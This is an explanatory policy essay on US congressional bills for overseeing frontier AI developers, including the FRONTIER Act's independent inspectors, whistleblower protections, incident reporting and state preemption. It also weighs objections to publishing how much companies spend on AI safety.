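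The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report violations of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took too long, go to federal court. But a complaint that a team got 4 percent instead of 20 might not qualify unless the employee could tie the shortage to a specific danger. No committee has met to amend and vote on the House bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

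Several other bills focus on models and incidents. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to DHS, but only those that happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach, which came to light two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test, so the bill might not cover similar events. A bill described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* also relies on developers to report. Sen. Warner's office (2026) published a bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with some members chosen by the Commerce Secretary and the head of CISA.

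Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents. The caucus can start at once because it needs no new law, but as an informal group it cannot issue subpoenas.

### What the FRONTIER Act would let inspectors see

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. The bill went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that in September Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing.

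The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply its strictest rules to companies that in the previous three years had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that about five companies qualify. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private inspector licensed by the Commerce Department. The company would have to give the inspector unredacted records and access to staff on request, or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The inspector would report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

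The inspector would judge whether the company's safety plan, governance and monitoring were adequate, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own plan. An inspector who doubted the monitoring could reasonably ask how many people did it and how much computing power they had. But the inspection rules do not mention headcount or budgets, so another inspector could choose not to ask. Under the bill, safeguards are also acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could therefore pass with a very small safety team if the inspector expected large enough benefits.

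*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* objects that the bill gives the government no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. The objection is largely fair for incident reports, but it overlooks the inspections. The company and its inspector would have to show the Commerce Department and the Attorney General the unredacted assessment and supporting materials on request. If the inspector had collected the computing logs, officials could read them. The public would get a redacted report and could not obtain the rest under the Freedom of Information Act.

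The commentary is right that the bill drops an earlier draft's whistleblower protection. That draft would have given reinstatement and double back pay to employees who suffered retaliation, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it would not protect an employee fired for doing so.

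As introduced, the bill could also weaken the employee's case in California. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. California would probably lose its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The bill's own ban covers only the report that a company publishes with a new model, so it would not cover a false claim in an interview, though California could still use its general consumer protection law.

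Trahan has since changed her mind about the override. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement, Lau and colleagues write. That could give auditors access to some records of computing power, but those records would not necessarily show how much went to safety.

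### Objections to opening the books

Companies can reasonably treat how they allocate chips as a trade secret, because a competitor who saw the logs might work out which research a developer thought most promising and when it planned to train its next model. But an investigator could publish only the safety team's share of chips for a past quarter and keep the rest confidential. Congress accepted similar terms when it read the Columbia board's interviews without publishing them. The public would have to trust the investigator's calculation of the share, so a second official body should be able to check it.

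Security is a harder problem, because a report that a developer had only three people monitoring its models at night would help attackers as well as inform the public. An investigator could delay publication until the company hired more people, but a company that never did would keep the figure secret indefinitely. Figures for long-term research are less sensitive, because an attacker gains little from learning that a team received 4 percent of the chips instead of 20.

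Another objection is that too many bodies would ask for the same records. When the government was considering a cyber equivalent of the NTSB in 2021, Tatyana Bolton said in R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?* that the timelines alone would make one "almost impossible". She wanted the government to sort out existing agencies' roles first. The Cyber Safety Review Board later completed a review in less than eight months, but her point about roles still applies because a developer could face a new board, a federal inspector, an Illinois auditor and the European Commission.

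*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December panel where Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for a single national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections instead. Under either approach, a shared definition of safety spending would reduce the duplication, because a company could calculate its figures once and send them to everyone.

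Investigations can also make people less candid. Engineers may stop writing frank memos if they expect to see them in a hearing, and executives may stop making precise promises. Congress could limit the effect on engineers by barring the use of a board's report in lawsuits, as it did for the NTSB. Companies are also less likely to stop keeping spending records than to stop writing memos, because they need those records to run their business. Executives would probably still avoid precise promises unless every large developer had to report the same figures.

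An accident board also can do little for an employee who complains before anything has gone wrong. Markey's board could look at near misses, but a shortage of research on future models may produce no near miss for years, and by then the people who made the decision may have left. Routine audits avoid this problem, as congressional auditors showed at NASA in 1990. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill would have the same audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office, report each year, but only on whether there were enough inspectors and whether they were independent of the AI industry. Congress could add a table of what each developer spent on safety, but it would first have to agree on what to count.
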